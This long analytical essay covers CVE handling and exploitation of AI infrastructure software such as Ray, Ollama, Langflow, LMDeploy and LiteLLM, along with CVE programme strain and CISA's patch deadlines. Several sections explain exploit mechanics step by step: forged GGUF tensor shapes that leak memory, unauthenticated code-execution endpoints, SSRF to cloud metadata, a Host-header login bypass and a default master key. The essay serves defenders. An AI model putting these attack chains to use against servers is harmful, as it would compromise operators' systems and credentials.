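In all three cases, an attacker submits a job without logging in. The cases differ in whether the operator followed Anyscale's rules. A developer who ran Ray on localhost had followed them, and the attack still worked, so Anyscale could acknowledge that flaw without giving up its position on the others.

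Ray's maintainers made the same distinction in February 2026. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27482, a flaw that let a web page delete jobs or shut down services. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.54.0. The record classifies it as missing authentication, the same type that Bishop Fox had assigned to the disputed flaw.

### Why scanners miss a disputed flaw

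NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) includes Anyscale's objection in the description, next to the statement that a remote attacker can run code. A reader can weigh the two and decide what to do, but most companies rely on a scanner. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed records. The flaw was also missing from OSV in March 2024, though it had been added by November 2025.

Scanners that do include the flaw have an incomplete list of affected versions to work from. The description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox examined, although later versions also ran jobs without a login. If a scanner matches only those two, a company running 2.40 gets no alert. If it treats every version as affected, the alert appears even for clusters safely behind a firewall, and it never goes away because there is no fixed version to install. After a few months, somebody will probably mute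 it, and it will stay muted if a colleague later opens the dashboard to the internet.

The record also seems to have the wrong flaw type. NVD lists CWE-918, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to other machines. Bishop Fox had also reported a flaw of that type, and its original post swapped the two CVE IDs. Bishop Fox corrected the post on 4 December 2023, but the NVD page still listed CWE-918 when it was last modified two years later. Someone searching NVD for missing authentication would not find the best-known example in the ML software stack.

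Checking whether outsiders can reach the dashboard is more useful than checking the Ray version. Ray added a command that does this check in version 2.11.0, according to Ray's *Releases*. Some distributors also restrict access themselves. Red Hat, for example, isolates Ray clusters by default in OpenShift AI 3.0, its platform for AI workloads, so customers don't have to read Ray's security guide to get that isolation.

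### From optional tokens to a new default

Ray's authentication uses a token, a secret that every machine in the cluster and every user's computer must have. Ray rejects jobs sent without it. This check would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first step unless the attackers had already stolen a token. It also stops the browser attack, because a malicious page can't read the token from the developer's disk.

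While it was optional, the token probably did little to protect the clusters most at risk, because operators who had missed the warning about firewalls were unlikely to find and turn on a new security setting. In August 2026, nine months after the release, Saglam still described the token as opt-in and said Anyscale was working to make it the default.

Ray has begun making that change. According to its documentation from mid-November 2026, version 2.59 turns on authentication by default for local clusters. Ray creates a token automatically when a Python script starts the cluster. If the user starts the cluster from the command line and has no token, Ray prints a warning and runs without authentication.

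Version 2.61 closes this gap and extends the default to all clusters, including those with many machines. According to Ray's development documentation from later that month, the command will then fail if no token exists. Operators can still opt out, but they must do so on every machine, and Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. The mid-November documentation advises users to distribute tokens before they upgrade, since a machine without one will no longer be able to join. Clusters on older versions keep the old default, and people often copy old configurations for years, as the GitHub templates showed.

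Anyscale's worry about false security had some basis. All users share one token, which never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Anyone who can watch the traffic can copy the token and submit any job. Ray's documentation still tells users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption. These weaknesses are a reason to keep the firewall as well as the token, rather than to have no login.

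### Whether the supplier's security model should decide

Some version of Anyscale's argument has to be right, because many useful programs run commands for their users, including remote login tools and data scientists' notebooks. Judging whether such a program has a flaw requires knowing who is supposed to use it, and the supplier usually knows this best. If CNAs ignored the supplier's account, they could assign a CVE ID to any powerful feature, and companies would get alerts about software that works as intended and that they can't patch.

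Suppliers write their own security models, so a supplier could avoid an embarrassing CVE record by declaring that its product is only for trusted networks, even if it knows that customers use it elsewhere. The CVE definition guards against this by covering implicit security policies as well as explicit ones. Most people who install a web dashboard on an expensive cluster probably expect that strangers can't run programs on it.

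Widespread attacks don't settle the question either. Attackers also break into servers with weak passwords, and nobody assigns CVE IDs to those break-ins. But the attacks show that many operators misunderstood or ignored Ray's security model, and the supplier is in the best position to correct that. Anyscale could have changed the default once, instead of relying on thousands of operators to notice the warning and set up a firewall.

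The CVE rules make an exception for insecure defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. Those two conditions are a better test of whether a flaw deserves a CVE record than the supplier's word. Ray did poorly on both in 2023, when experts had not heard of the Jobs API and an official guide encouraged users to expose the dashboard. Its case was stronger by late 2025, after two years of publicity and clearer warnings. By this test, CVE-2023-48022 deserved its record and the rejection of CVE-2025-34351 is defensible, though the rejection's reference to the "vendor's product security model" gives suppliers more power than the test does.

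The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, had discussed permanent disputes two months before that rejection, according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2025). Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions. Others preferred to leave both views in the record so that users could judge. The Board planned to compile a list of all open disputes for review.

A final decision would help with scanners, which can't resolve conflicting claims. But Ray's disputed record gave defenders a CVE number under which Oligo and others could report the attacks, and a rejection would have taken that away. NVD hides rejected records from its search results by default. The record could also be made more useful without settling the dispute. Its description already mentions the optional token in 2.52.0, and it could name 2.61 as the version that requires a login by default, which would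 finally give scanners a version to check for.

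## Ollama: a flaw fixed months before it had a CVE ID

In February 2026, the developers of Ollama, a popular inference server, fixed a flaw that let strangers copy other users' conversations out of the server's memory. No CVE record described the flaw until 1 May, 65 days after the fix, so until then companies running older versions could get no CVE alert about it. The delay came in a year when AI tools were finding flaws faster than people could number, describe and fix them. Ray's missing login, by contrast, had a CVE ID for two years before Anyscale offered any fix.

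### A tensor larger than its data

Ollama runs language models on a company's own servers or on a laptop. Users can download a ready-made model, or upload a model file and have Ollama build a model from it. The uploaded file is often in GGUF, the data-only format that llama.cpp also reads. The file records each tensor's shape and number type.

While building the model, Ollama can also quantize it, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory. The F32 format uses four bytes per number and F16 uses two. Ollama converts every tensor to F32 first and then to the format the user asked for, so its developers didn't have to write a separate conversion for every pair of formats.

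The first conversion has to know how many numbers to read. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a report by the security company that found the flaw, explains that Ollama got this count by multiplying the tensor's dimensions together. A tensor of 3 by 3 by 3 gives 27. Ollama never checked whether the file held that many numbers, and an attacker can write any shape into a file. If the shape promises a million F16 numbers, Ollama reads

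1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 bytes

even if the file contains only a small fraction of that. The rest comes from whatever lies next to the buffer on the heap, and Ollama writes it into the new model as if it were weights. Go, the language of this part of Ollama, normally stops a program that reads outside a buffer, but the developers had used a package called `unsafe` that bypasses those checks.

The attacker still has to keep the stolen text readable, and most quantization formats would scramble it because they lose precision. Converting F16 to F32 loses nothing, so the attacker labels the tensor F16 and asks for F32. The second conversion then leaves the data unchanged.

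Getting the file out is also easy. Ollama can upload a model to a registry, and if the model's name looks like a web address, Ollama sends the model there. The attacker therefore uses their own server's address as the model's name. The whole attack takes three requests (upload the file, create the model, push it to the attacker's server), and none requires a login.

TensorFlow's CVE-2022-41880 was a similar mistake and also scored 9.1, but its bad number had to come from the training data, whereas anyone who can reach an Ollama server can supply one.

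### What leaked and how many servers were exposed

Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server running Llama 3.1 while three people chatted with the model from their own machines. The stolen file contained users' prompts, other models' system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), and the server's environment variables, which often include API keys. Engineers also connect coding tools such as Claude Code to Ollama, and the files and command output those tools handle pass through the same memory.

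Cyera says this leaks the entire memory of the process, which goes somewhat beyond the demonstration. One attack copies the memory after the buffer, and the attacker can't choose what is there. Repeating the attack would yield more, though a read that runs too far would probably crash the server. The risk of a crash may also explain the score of 9.1, since a flaw that only exposes data gets 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* gives 9.3, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates the flaw "Important", one level below critical.

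The headline's figure of 300,000 servers comes from Cyera, which says that roughly this many Ollama servers are open to the internet but doesn't say how it counted them. The Hacker News then reported that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". Even if Cyera's count of exposed servers is right, fewer were probably still vulnerable in May, because the fix had been available for two months and some copies of Ollama update themselves.

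Cyera also says that Ollama listens on every network interface by default. But The Hacker News says the Windows version listens only on localhost, and *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) gives localhost as the general default. Cyera may have been thinking of servers in containers, which often accept connections from beyond localhost. Cyera reports no real attacks.

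### From the report to the record

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 13 February | Cyera asks Ollama to acknowledge the report |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges the flaw, shares a fix and asks Cyera to request the CVE ID itself |
| 26 February | Cyera proposes a GitHub security advisory as a faster route than MITRE |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a CVE ID from MITRE |
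| 26 March | Cyera asks MITRE for news |
| 26 April | Cyera turns to Echo, a company that is a CNA |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 1 May | The CVE record becomes public |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes its technical report |

These dates come from Cyera's timeline, which also lists a request by Cyera for a status update on 29 February 2026. That date didn't exist, so the timeline may contain other small errors. NewMaxx dates the release of the fixed version, 0.17.1, to 25 February.

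Ollama's developers produced a fix in 23 days, well within the usual 90. Getting a CVE ID took much longer. MITRE had the request for 55 days without resolving it, and Echo then assigned an ID in two. Eylam Milner, Echo's co-founder, says in ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get an ID almost immediately while others take "weeks or even months", depending on who handles them. The Ollama dates support this, though Milner has an interest in the comparison.

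MITRE probably didn't miss a firm deadline. The 72-hour limit in the CVE rules starts when a flaw becomes public, and Cyera had kept its report private. Cyera could have triggered the limit by publishing without an ID, but this would have told attackers about the flaw before most users knew they had to update. The rules therefore put less pressure on a CNA when a researcher keeps a flaw private to protect users.

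A GitHub advisory would have avoided the wait for MITRE, but Ollama's developers would have had to cooperate, and they had already left it to Cyera to get a CVE ID. The timeline lists no reply to the proposal.

### What operators could not see

Until the flaw had a CVE ID, a vulnerability scanner that works from CVE records could not flag it in an old copy of Ollama. EPSS and the KEV catalog could not have helped either, since both cover only flaws with CVE IDs.

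Careful operators who also read the release notes for 0.17.1 would have found no mention of security. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, an update request in a US defence software repository, reproduces the notes. They list six changes, including support for a new family of models and lower memory use. One change concerned how Ollama quantizes new models, but on a different engine and for a different reason. Another let users switch off automatic update downloads. Cyera had warned Ollama on 26 February that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless the developers marked it as a security fix.

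Releasing a fix without announcing the flaw can give users time to update before attackers learn where to look. This works best when the code is secret and most copies update automatically. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker could compare version 0.17.0 with 0.17.1 and find the new check. Google's analysts told Greig (*Google*, 2026) that attackers may find it easier to have language models study such differences than to discover new flaws.

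Many servers also stay on one version until someone has a reason to upgrade. The defence repository's request would move from version 0.12.11 straight to 0.24.0, skipping dozens of releases, including 0.17.1, which contained the fix. A reviewer deciding whether to hurry would have found no reason to in the 0.17.1 release notes. Maintainers may be justified in staying silent for a few days, but when users have to install a fix by hand, they should announce it soon afterwards.

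Two other Ollama flaws, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249, had CVE IDs but no fix. The security company Striga reported in January that the Windows updater didn't check the signature on an update and let the update server control where files were saved. An attacker who controls the update server could combine these flaws to run a program every time the user logs in. Striga published the flaws after 90 days, while they were still unpatched. Windows users were advised to turn off automatic updates, which meant they had to install later security fixes by hand.

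### More than 100,000 records in a year

Cyera's request reached MITRE early in a record year for vulnerability disclosures. Greig reports that Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) gives nearly 17,500 for October, about four times as many as a year earlier. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

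AI is probably the main cause of the growth in recorded flaws, though nobody can say how large its share is. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), says AI research undeniably accounts for most of the growth. But VulnCheck could credit only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Part of the gap may arise because finders don't have to disclose their tools and because much of the surge came after June.

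Counting practices also affect the total, as @IT's *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識* (2026) points out. In September, for example, the CVE Board began preparing a rule that each vulnerability must have its own CVE ID. The existing rules say only that it should. The change would raise the count even if no one found any new flaws.

Many more flaws may lack CVE records. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a family of models especially good at finding flaws. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That is more than the CVE programme had recorded from all sources by mid-November, so many of these flaws can't have had records by then. Some may never need one, for instance if a company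 found them in code it hadn't released.

### What the NVD's decision means for ML packages

The National Vulnerability Database had fallen behind before most of this surge. In its 15 April notice, NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. NIST therefore decided to prioritize exploited flaws, federal software and critical software.

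Three other changes in the notice matter for ML packages. NIST moved its unfinished records from before 1 March 2026, about 29,000 according to NDTV, into the "Not Scheduled" category, except for flaws in the KEV catalog, which it had always put first. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. And it re-analyses an edited record only if it knows the edit materially affects its own data. If MITRE corrected the list of affected Ray versions, for example, somebody might have to tell NIST before the correction reached scanners that rely on the NVD.

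Ollama's record appeared two weeks after the new policy began, and whether it qualifies for enrichment is open to interpretation. The definition of critical software, as summarised by The Hacker News (2026), includes programs with privileged access to computing resources and programs that control access to data. An inference server arguably fits both descriptions, but NIST's list of product types doesn't include one. Ollama has a stronger case under federal use, since a US defence repository carries it. A small package such as LMCache, easily overlooked among hundreds of others, is less likely to qualify on any of these grounds.

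Even without enrichment, the Ollama record is fairly good, because it identifies the faulty function and lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. For weaker records, a company can ask NIST for help, but it would first have to notice that something was missing, and NIST promises to act only "as resources allow".

### What the July forum found

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July. Some participants said they were getting at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Their main difficulty was now checking the reports, removing duplicates and deciding which ones mattered, rather than finding flaws, and many described burnout.

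Bad reports have also become harder to recognise. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia described submissions with fabricated evidence, and Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, had seen reports about files and functions that didn't exist in the project. Participants said that obviously careless reports were disappearing, but that long, professional-looking ones could still be wrong. Even accurate reports can waste time. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies find a flaw themselves and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later.

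Language models are also unreliable at filling in the records. Galinkin said they tend to exaggerate severity when asked directly for a score and do better when they assess each CVSS property separately. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found them better at telling whether code is vulnerable than at choosing the right CWE type.

AI also saved some work, especially in drafting records and reproducing flaws. At the bank Capital One, about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. Researchers tended to report such benefits, while open-source maintainers saw little reduction in manual work. This difference is perhaps the most important finding, because maintainers have to produce most of the fixes. Clubic reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had already closed its bug bounty in January because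 AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team.

The survey was a trial run among people who chose to attend a meeting on this subject, so it may overstate the strain. A minority said nothing meaningful had changed.

### Letting AI companies assign CVE IDs

In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which companies that build the most advanced models can become CNAs for flaws they find in other people's products.

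The AI company must first check who else could assign the ID. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must not assign one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. In other cases, it contacts the supplier and explains that the supplier may choose any CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA and no other CNA has assigned an ID and published a record within 72 hours, the AI company can do both itself.

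This differs from the 72-hour limit that didn't help Cyera, because the flaw doesn't have to be public first. If an AI company in the pilot had found the Ollama flaw and reported it on 2 February, it could have assigned an ID by about 5 February, assuming the time limit runs from the first contact. But publishing the record then would have exposed users for almost three weeks before a fix existed. Participants are also told to minimise such avoidable exposure, so the sensible course would be to assign the ID early and publish the record with the fix on 25 February.

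Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. Human validation addresses the forum's main complaint, but it limits how much the pilot can speed things up. At one hour per flaw, one person working full-time would need about 70 years to check 129,000 flaws.

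The duty applies to CVE records, not to every report an AI company sends. In October, Anthropic started sending unreviewed, model-generated reports to open-source projects that had asked for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These projects get the reports sooner but must check them themselves.

The pilot also bars participants from assigning an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". This rule would have kept many of TensorFlow's harmless crashes from getting IDs. But the word "or" means that lack of support alone is enough to refuse one. Anyscale did not support putting Ray's dashboard on the open internet, so a strict reader could refuse an ID for the missing login even though attackers were using it on hundreds of clusters.

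According to the CVE Board's minutes for 19 August, the pilot works within the existing CNA rules. The Board still planned to convene a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit for them.

### Overload or better naming

Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security told the July forum that talk of a vulnerability "apocalypse" does harm. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming programme, and that a longer list mostly means more organisations are documenting flaws that used to go unrecorded. The Ollama flaw was just as dangerous on 30 April as on 1 May, when it had a public record. On this view, the growth helps defenders because they can look up more of the flaws that exist.

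Counts of exploited flaws partly support this view. NDTV reports that CISA had confirmed attacks on 283 flaws by early November, compared with 245 in all of 2025, while the number of records had nearly doubled. VulnCheck's broader catalogue is less reassuring. It added 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026, and the exploited share of all records has stayed near 1.4%. If that share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.

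The evidence of overload comes from the people who do the work. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that CNAs of last resort face growing queues, and NIST has stopped trying to analyse everything. An unmanageable queue also undermines the naming that Gamblin defends, because a flaw has no public name while it waits.

AI is at most a partial explanation for Ollama's delay. Cyera asked MITRE for an ID on 2 March, five weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the year's growth in submissions came later. MITRE hasn't explained the wait. Submissions were already rising, but the request also had no deadline, and the developers had handed over the task of getting an ID. More staff would help with the rising submissions. Fixing the other two problems would take a time limit for private requests and maintainers who publish an advisory with each security fix.

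In a September paper, CISA described moving the CVE program from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era", and its plans include improving the CNAs of last resort, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). An expert told ITPro that the framework sets no deadlines.

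## Langflow and LiteLLM: attacks within hours or weeks of disclosure

The Ollama flaw went 65 days without a CVE record, and Cyera reported no attacks on it. In March 2026, somebody tried to exploit a new flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after the flaw's advisory appeared, even though no exploit code was public. Attackers have also exploited several flaws in the LiteLLM gateway. The US government now gives its agencies as little as three days to fix such flaws.

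### A workflow builder and a gateway

Langflow users build an application, called a flow, by connecting boxes on a screen. One box might fetch a document and the next might pass it to a language model. A box can also contain Python code, which the Langflow server runs. Like Ray, Langflow runs its users' code by design, so its security depends on who can submit that code. The server usually also holds the API keys and database passwords that the flows need.

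LiteLLM is the gateway that holds a company's keys for all its model providers. It can also connect models to outside tools, such as databases and code repositories, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. The flaws described here are mistakes in LiteLLM's own code, unlike the poisoned releases that attackers published in March 2026.

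### Three ways to run code on Langflow

Langflow has an endpoint (a web address that accepts one kind of request) for checking the code in a custom box. CVE-2025-3248, which became public in April 2025, describes a flaw in this endpoint, which required no login and ran part of the code it was checking. The endpoint ran only function definitions, but Python works out a function's default values while it reads the definition, so an attacker could put a system command there and it would run without the function being called. Langflow's developers added a login requirement in version 1.3.0.

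A researcher who studied that fix found CVE-2026-33017 in another endpoint. Langflow users can make flows public for visitors to run without an account, so the endpoint for building public flows has to work without a login. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), this endpoint also accepted a flow definition from the visitor and ran any Python code in it without a sandbox. An attacker needed only one request. The flaw affects versions before 1.9.0.

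The third flaw, CVE-2026-9198, again involved the code-checking endpoint. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes an automatic login that gave an administrator's token to anyone on the network who asked for one. An attacker could use the token to submit code for checking, so the login added in 2025 gave little protection on a default installation. The flaw affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, including those with both earlier fixes.

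IBM, Langflow's supplier, assigned the CVE ID for this default and fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1. Anyscale, by contrast, denied that Ray's missing login was a vulnerability.

Each of the three flaws gave outsiders a different way into a server that both stores keys and runs Python code. Patching such flaws one at a time may not be enough. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports that attackers were using another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, by July. Running each user's code in a sandbox without access to the keys would limit the damage from the next such flaw.

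### What Sysdig's decoys recorded

Sysdig, a company that sells attack detection software, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as honeypots within hours of the advisory for CVE-2026-33017. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attack reached a honeypot at 16:04 the next day.

The first four attacking addresses sent the same test within 35 minutes. The test made the server run a harmless command and send the result to an outside address, so the attacker could confirm that the flaw was exploitable. The requests were labeled as coming from nuclei, a scanning tool that runs tests from templates. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately from the advisory.

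Other attackers used their own scripts and went further. They listed files, tried to download a second program, and copied the server's environment variables and settings files. On a real Langflow server, those variables and files could contain cloud passwords and API keys for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. It believes the first four probably belonged to one operator. The other two both sent data to a single server, so there may have been only two attackers.

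Honeypots record attempts to exploit a flaw and what attackers do afterwards, but not how many real servers they break into. Sysdig's headline refers to attackers who "compromised Langflow AI pipelines", but all the attacks Sysdig describes were on its own honeypots. These also couldn't detect earlier attacks elsewhere, so the first attack came at most 20 hours after the advisory.

Sysdig sees this as part of a trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days for 2018 to hours for 2024. These figures cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited. They may also exaggerate the fall, because any 2024 flaws that are first exploited years later aren't counted yet, but this can hardly explain such a large drop.

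### An image address that leads inside the network

LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a server-side request forgery flaw (CVE-2026-33626). When a user sends the web address of a picture, the server fetches the picture for the model to describe. LMDeploy didn't check whether the address led to a private machine, so an attacker could make the server send requests to machines that outsiders couldn't reach.

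The most valuable of these places is often the cloud provider's metadata service, which answers requests only from the rented machine and can supply temporary passwords for the company's cloud account. In Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an attacker asked a honeypot to fetch those passwords as if they were a picture. The attacker then used the same trick to look for databases on the machine, and separately tried an endpoint that disconnects servers in an LMDeploy cluster. The attacker made ten requests in total, in under nine minutes.

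Sysdig says the attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication, counting from the advisory's appearance in GitHub's main database. But LMDeploy's developers had posted it on their own project page three days earlier. Counting from then, the delay was

72 hours + 12 hours 26 minutes = 84 hours 26 minutes

Sysdig uses the later date because project pages are hard to search. That date is a reasonable measure of when most people could have found the advisory, but an attacker watching the project had much longer to prepare. The result also comes from one attacker on one decoy, so it is weak evidence of how often people attack LMDeploy.

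Even before they patch, operators can prevent the worst outcome, an attacker using the LMDeploy flaw to get cloud passwords, by turning off Amazon's older metadata service. The newer service requires a token, which a program must obtain with a type of request that attackers can't send through the flaw.

### LiteLLM's connection test and its login

LiteLLM lets users test an MCP tool before they save its settings. Some tools run as programs on the same machine as LiteLLM, so the test has to start the program named in the settings. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-42271, was that LiteLLM would run any command the user entered. The user needed a valid LiteLLM key, but an employee who had one only to ask a model questions could use it to run commands on the machine that held all the company's provider keys.

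A flaw in Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, removed even that requirement. Starlette didn't properly check the Host value, which names the site a request is meant for. The security company Horizon3.ai confirmed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that an attacker could use this flaw to get past LiteLLM's login and then run commands through the connection test.

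Starlette's code rebuilds a request's full address by joining the Host value to the path of the requested page. This suggests that a false Host value could give the login check the address of a public page while LiteLLM still runs the connection test.

Horizon3.ai rates the combination of the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws 10.0, the maximum, although the LiteLLM flaw had seemed less serious when it required a key. Each CVE record scores only one flaw, a problem Abbasi raised at the CVE Program's July forum. A company that read only the LiteLLM record in April would have believed that outsiders couldn't use the flaw, and the Starlette flaw didn't become public until 26 May.

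CVE-2026-59822 is a separate mistake in LiteLLM's own login code. A request to an MCP tool can carry either a LiteLLM key or a token for the tool's own login system. According to Corgea, a code security company, LiteLLM first checked the token as one of its own keys. If that check failed, LiteLLM treated the token as one meant for the tool and let the request through, without checking whether the tool used such tokens. Any made-up token therefore worked, even a single letter. Version 1.84.0 accepts unknown tokens only if every tool in the request is set up to check them itself.

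This flaw doesn't by itself let an attacker run commands on the gateway. The damage depends on what the connected tools can do, which might include reading a company's support tickets or changing its source code.

Attackers can get into some LiteLLM servers without exploiting any of these flaws. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 294 accepted `sk-1234`, the default master key used throughout LiteLLM's setup guides. Of these, 191 required no key at all. Expert Insights reports that two common types of LiteLLM installation still ship with this default. A company that never changes the key remains exposed even after updating to a version without the login flaws.

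### What attackers took

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew LiteLLM well. LiteLLM's master key may not be in any file, so they ran a short Python program to search for it in LiteLLM's memory. On honeypots with the default key, they asked the model to name itself. They learned from the answer which provider's service they could steal or use at the owner's expense.

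Other attackers used the connection test to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their program sent LiteLLM a correct reply, so the test appeared to succeed, and then deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory. On a Langflow honeypot, an attacker hid a miner in a folder called `.claude`, the name Anthropic's coding tool uses for its settings folder.

Wiz also reports attacks on CVE-2026-59822, but its published example is weak evidence. In it, someone used a one-letter token to request a list of models, and the address for that list isn't one of the MCP addresses that Corgea lists as affected. The sender may have been scanning for any server that doesn't require a login.

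Attackers can also use stolen computing power to attack others. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, based on another company's honeypots, reports that attackers ran their own AI agents through exposed model servers and used the agents against third parties. The owner of such a server could end up paying for the computing used in the attack.

There is less evidence of harm to real companies. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions at a LiteLLM gateway, the document search system RAGFlow and the workflow tool Kestra. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) says these intrusions involved stolen credentials, reverse shells and cryptomining. Wiz says other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the Starlette flaw with LiteLLM's connection test.

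### From advisory to federal deadline

The main dates are below. All are in 2026 except those for the first flaw.

| Flaw | Made public | Fixed in | First known attack | KEV listing | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | April 2025 | 1.3.0 | By May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March | 1.9.0 | 18 March | 25 March | 8 April |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 18 April | 0.12.3 | 22 April | Not listed in April | None |
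| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 20 April | 1.83.7 | By 8 June | 8 June | 22 June |
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | 26 May | 1.0.1 | By 2 September | 2 September | 16 September |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | By 8 July | 1.84.0 | By 2 September | 2 September | 16 September |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | 17 July | 1.10.1 | By 4 August | 4 August | 7 August |

"By" means that attacks had begun by the date CISA listed the flaw, and they may have started much earlier. Sysdig set up honeypots straight away for the two flaws with the shortest delays. The difference between hours and weeks may therefore reflect differences in monitoring more than in how fast attackers worked. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks on another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, began within days of its publication.

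The old deadlines were too late for flaws like these. thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*, a copy of the KEV entry for CVE-2026-33017, lists a deadline of 8 April for agencies to act, which was 22 days after the advisory and three weeks after the first attack on Sysdig's honeypots.

### The three-day rule

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The deadline for each flaw now depends on four questions:

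- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every combination of answers:

| Answers to the other three questions | In the KEV catalog | Not in the catalog |
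|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days and an investigation | 3 days |
| Exposed, total control | 3 days and an investigation | 14 days |
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and an investigation | 60 days |
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Total control only | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
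| None of these | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

An agency with a public Langflow server would now have three days to fix a flaw like CVE-2026-33017, even before CISA listed it. But Sysdig measured only 20 hours between disclosure and the first attacks. When attacks start that quickly, taking the server off the internet is probably the better first step, and it also changes the agency's deadline.

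The investigation is meant to find out whether someone has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence from a machine's memory before installing the patch. This matters for LiteLLM because the miner Wiz found had deleted its files, and restarting the server could destroy the remaining evidence.

CISA also judges each flaw separately under the directive. The September deadlines for Starlette and LiteLLM were 14 days. If those dates assume a public server, CISA must have considered each flaw neither automatable nor enough for total control. That judgment may be fair for the Starlette flaw alone, but an attacker who combines that flaw with CVE-2026-42271 gains full control of LiteLLM. The judgment is harder to justify for CVE-2026-59822, since a script can easily send a made-up token.

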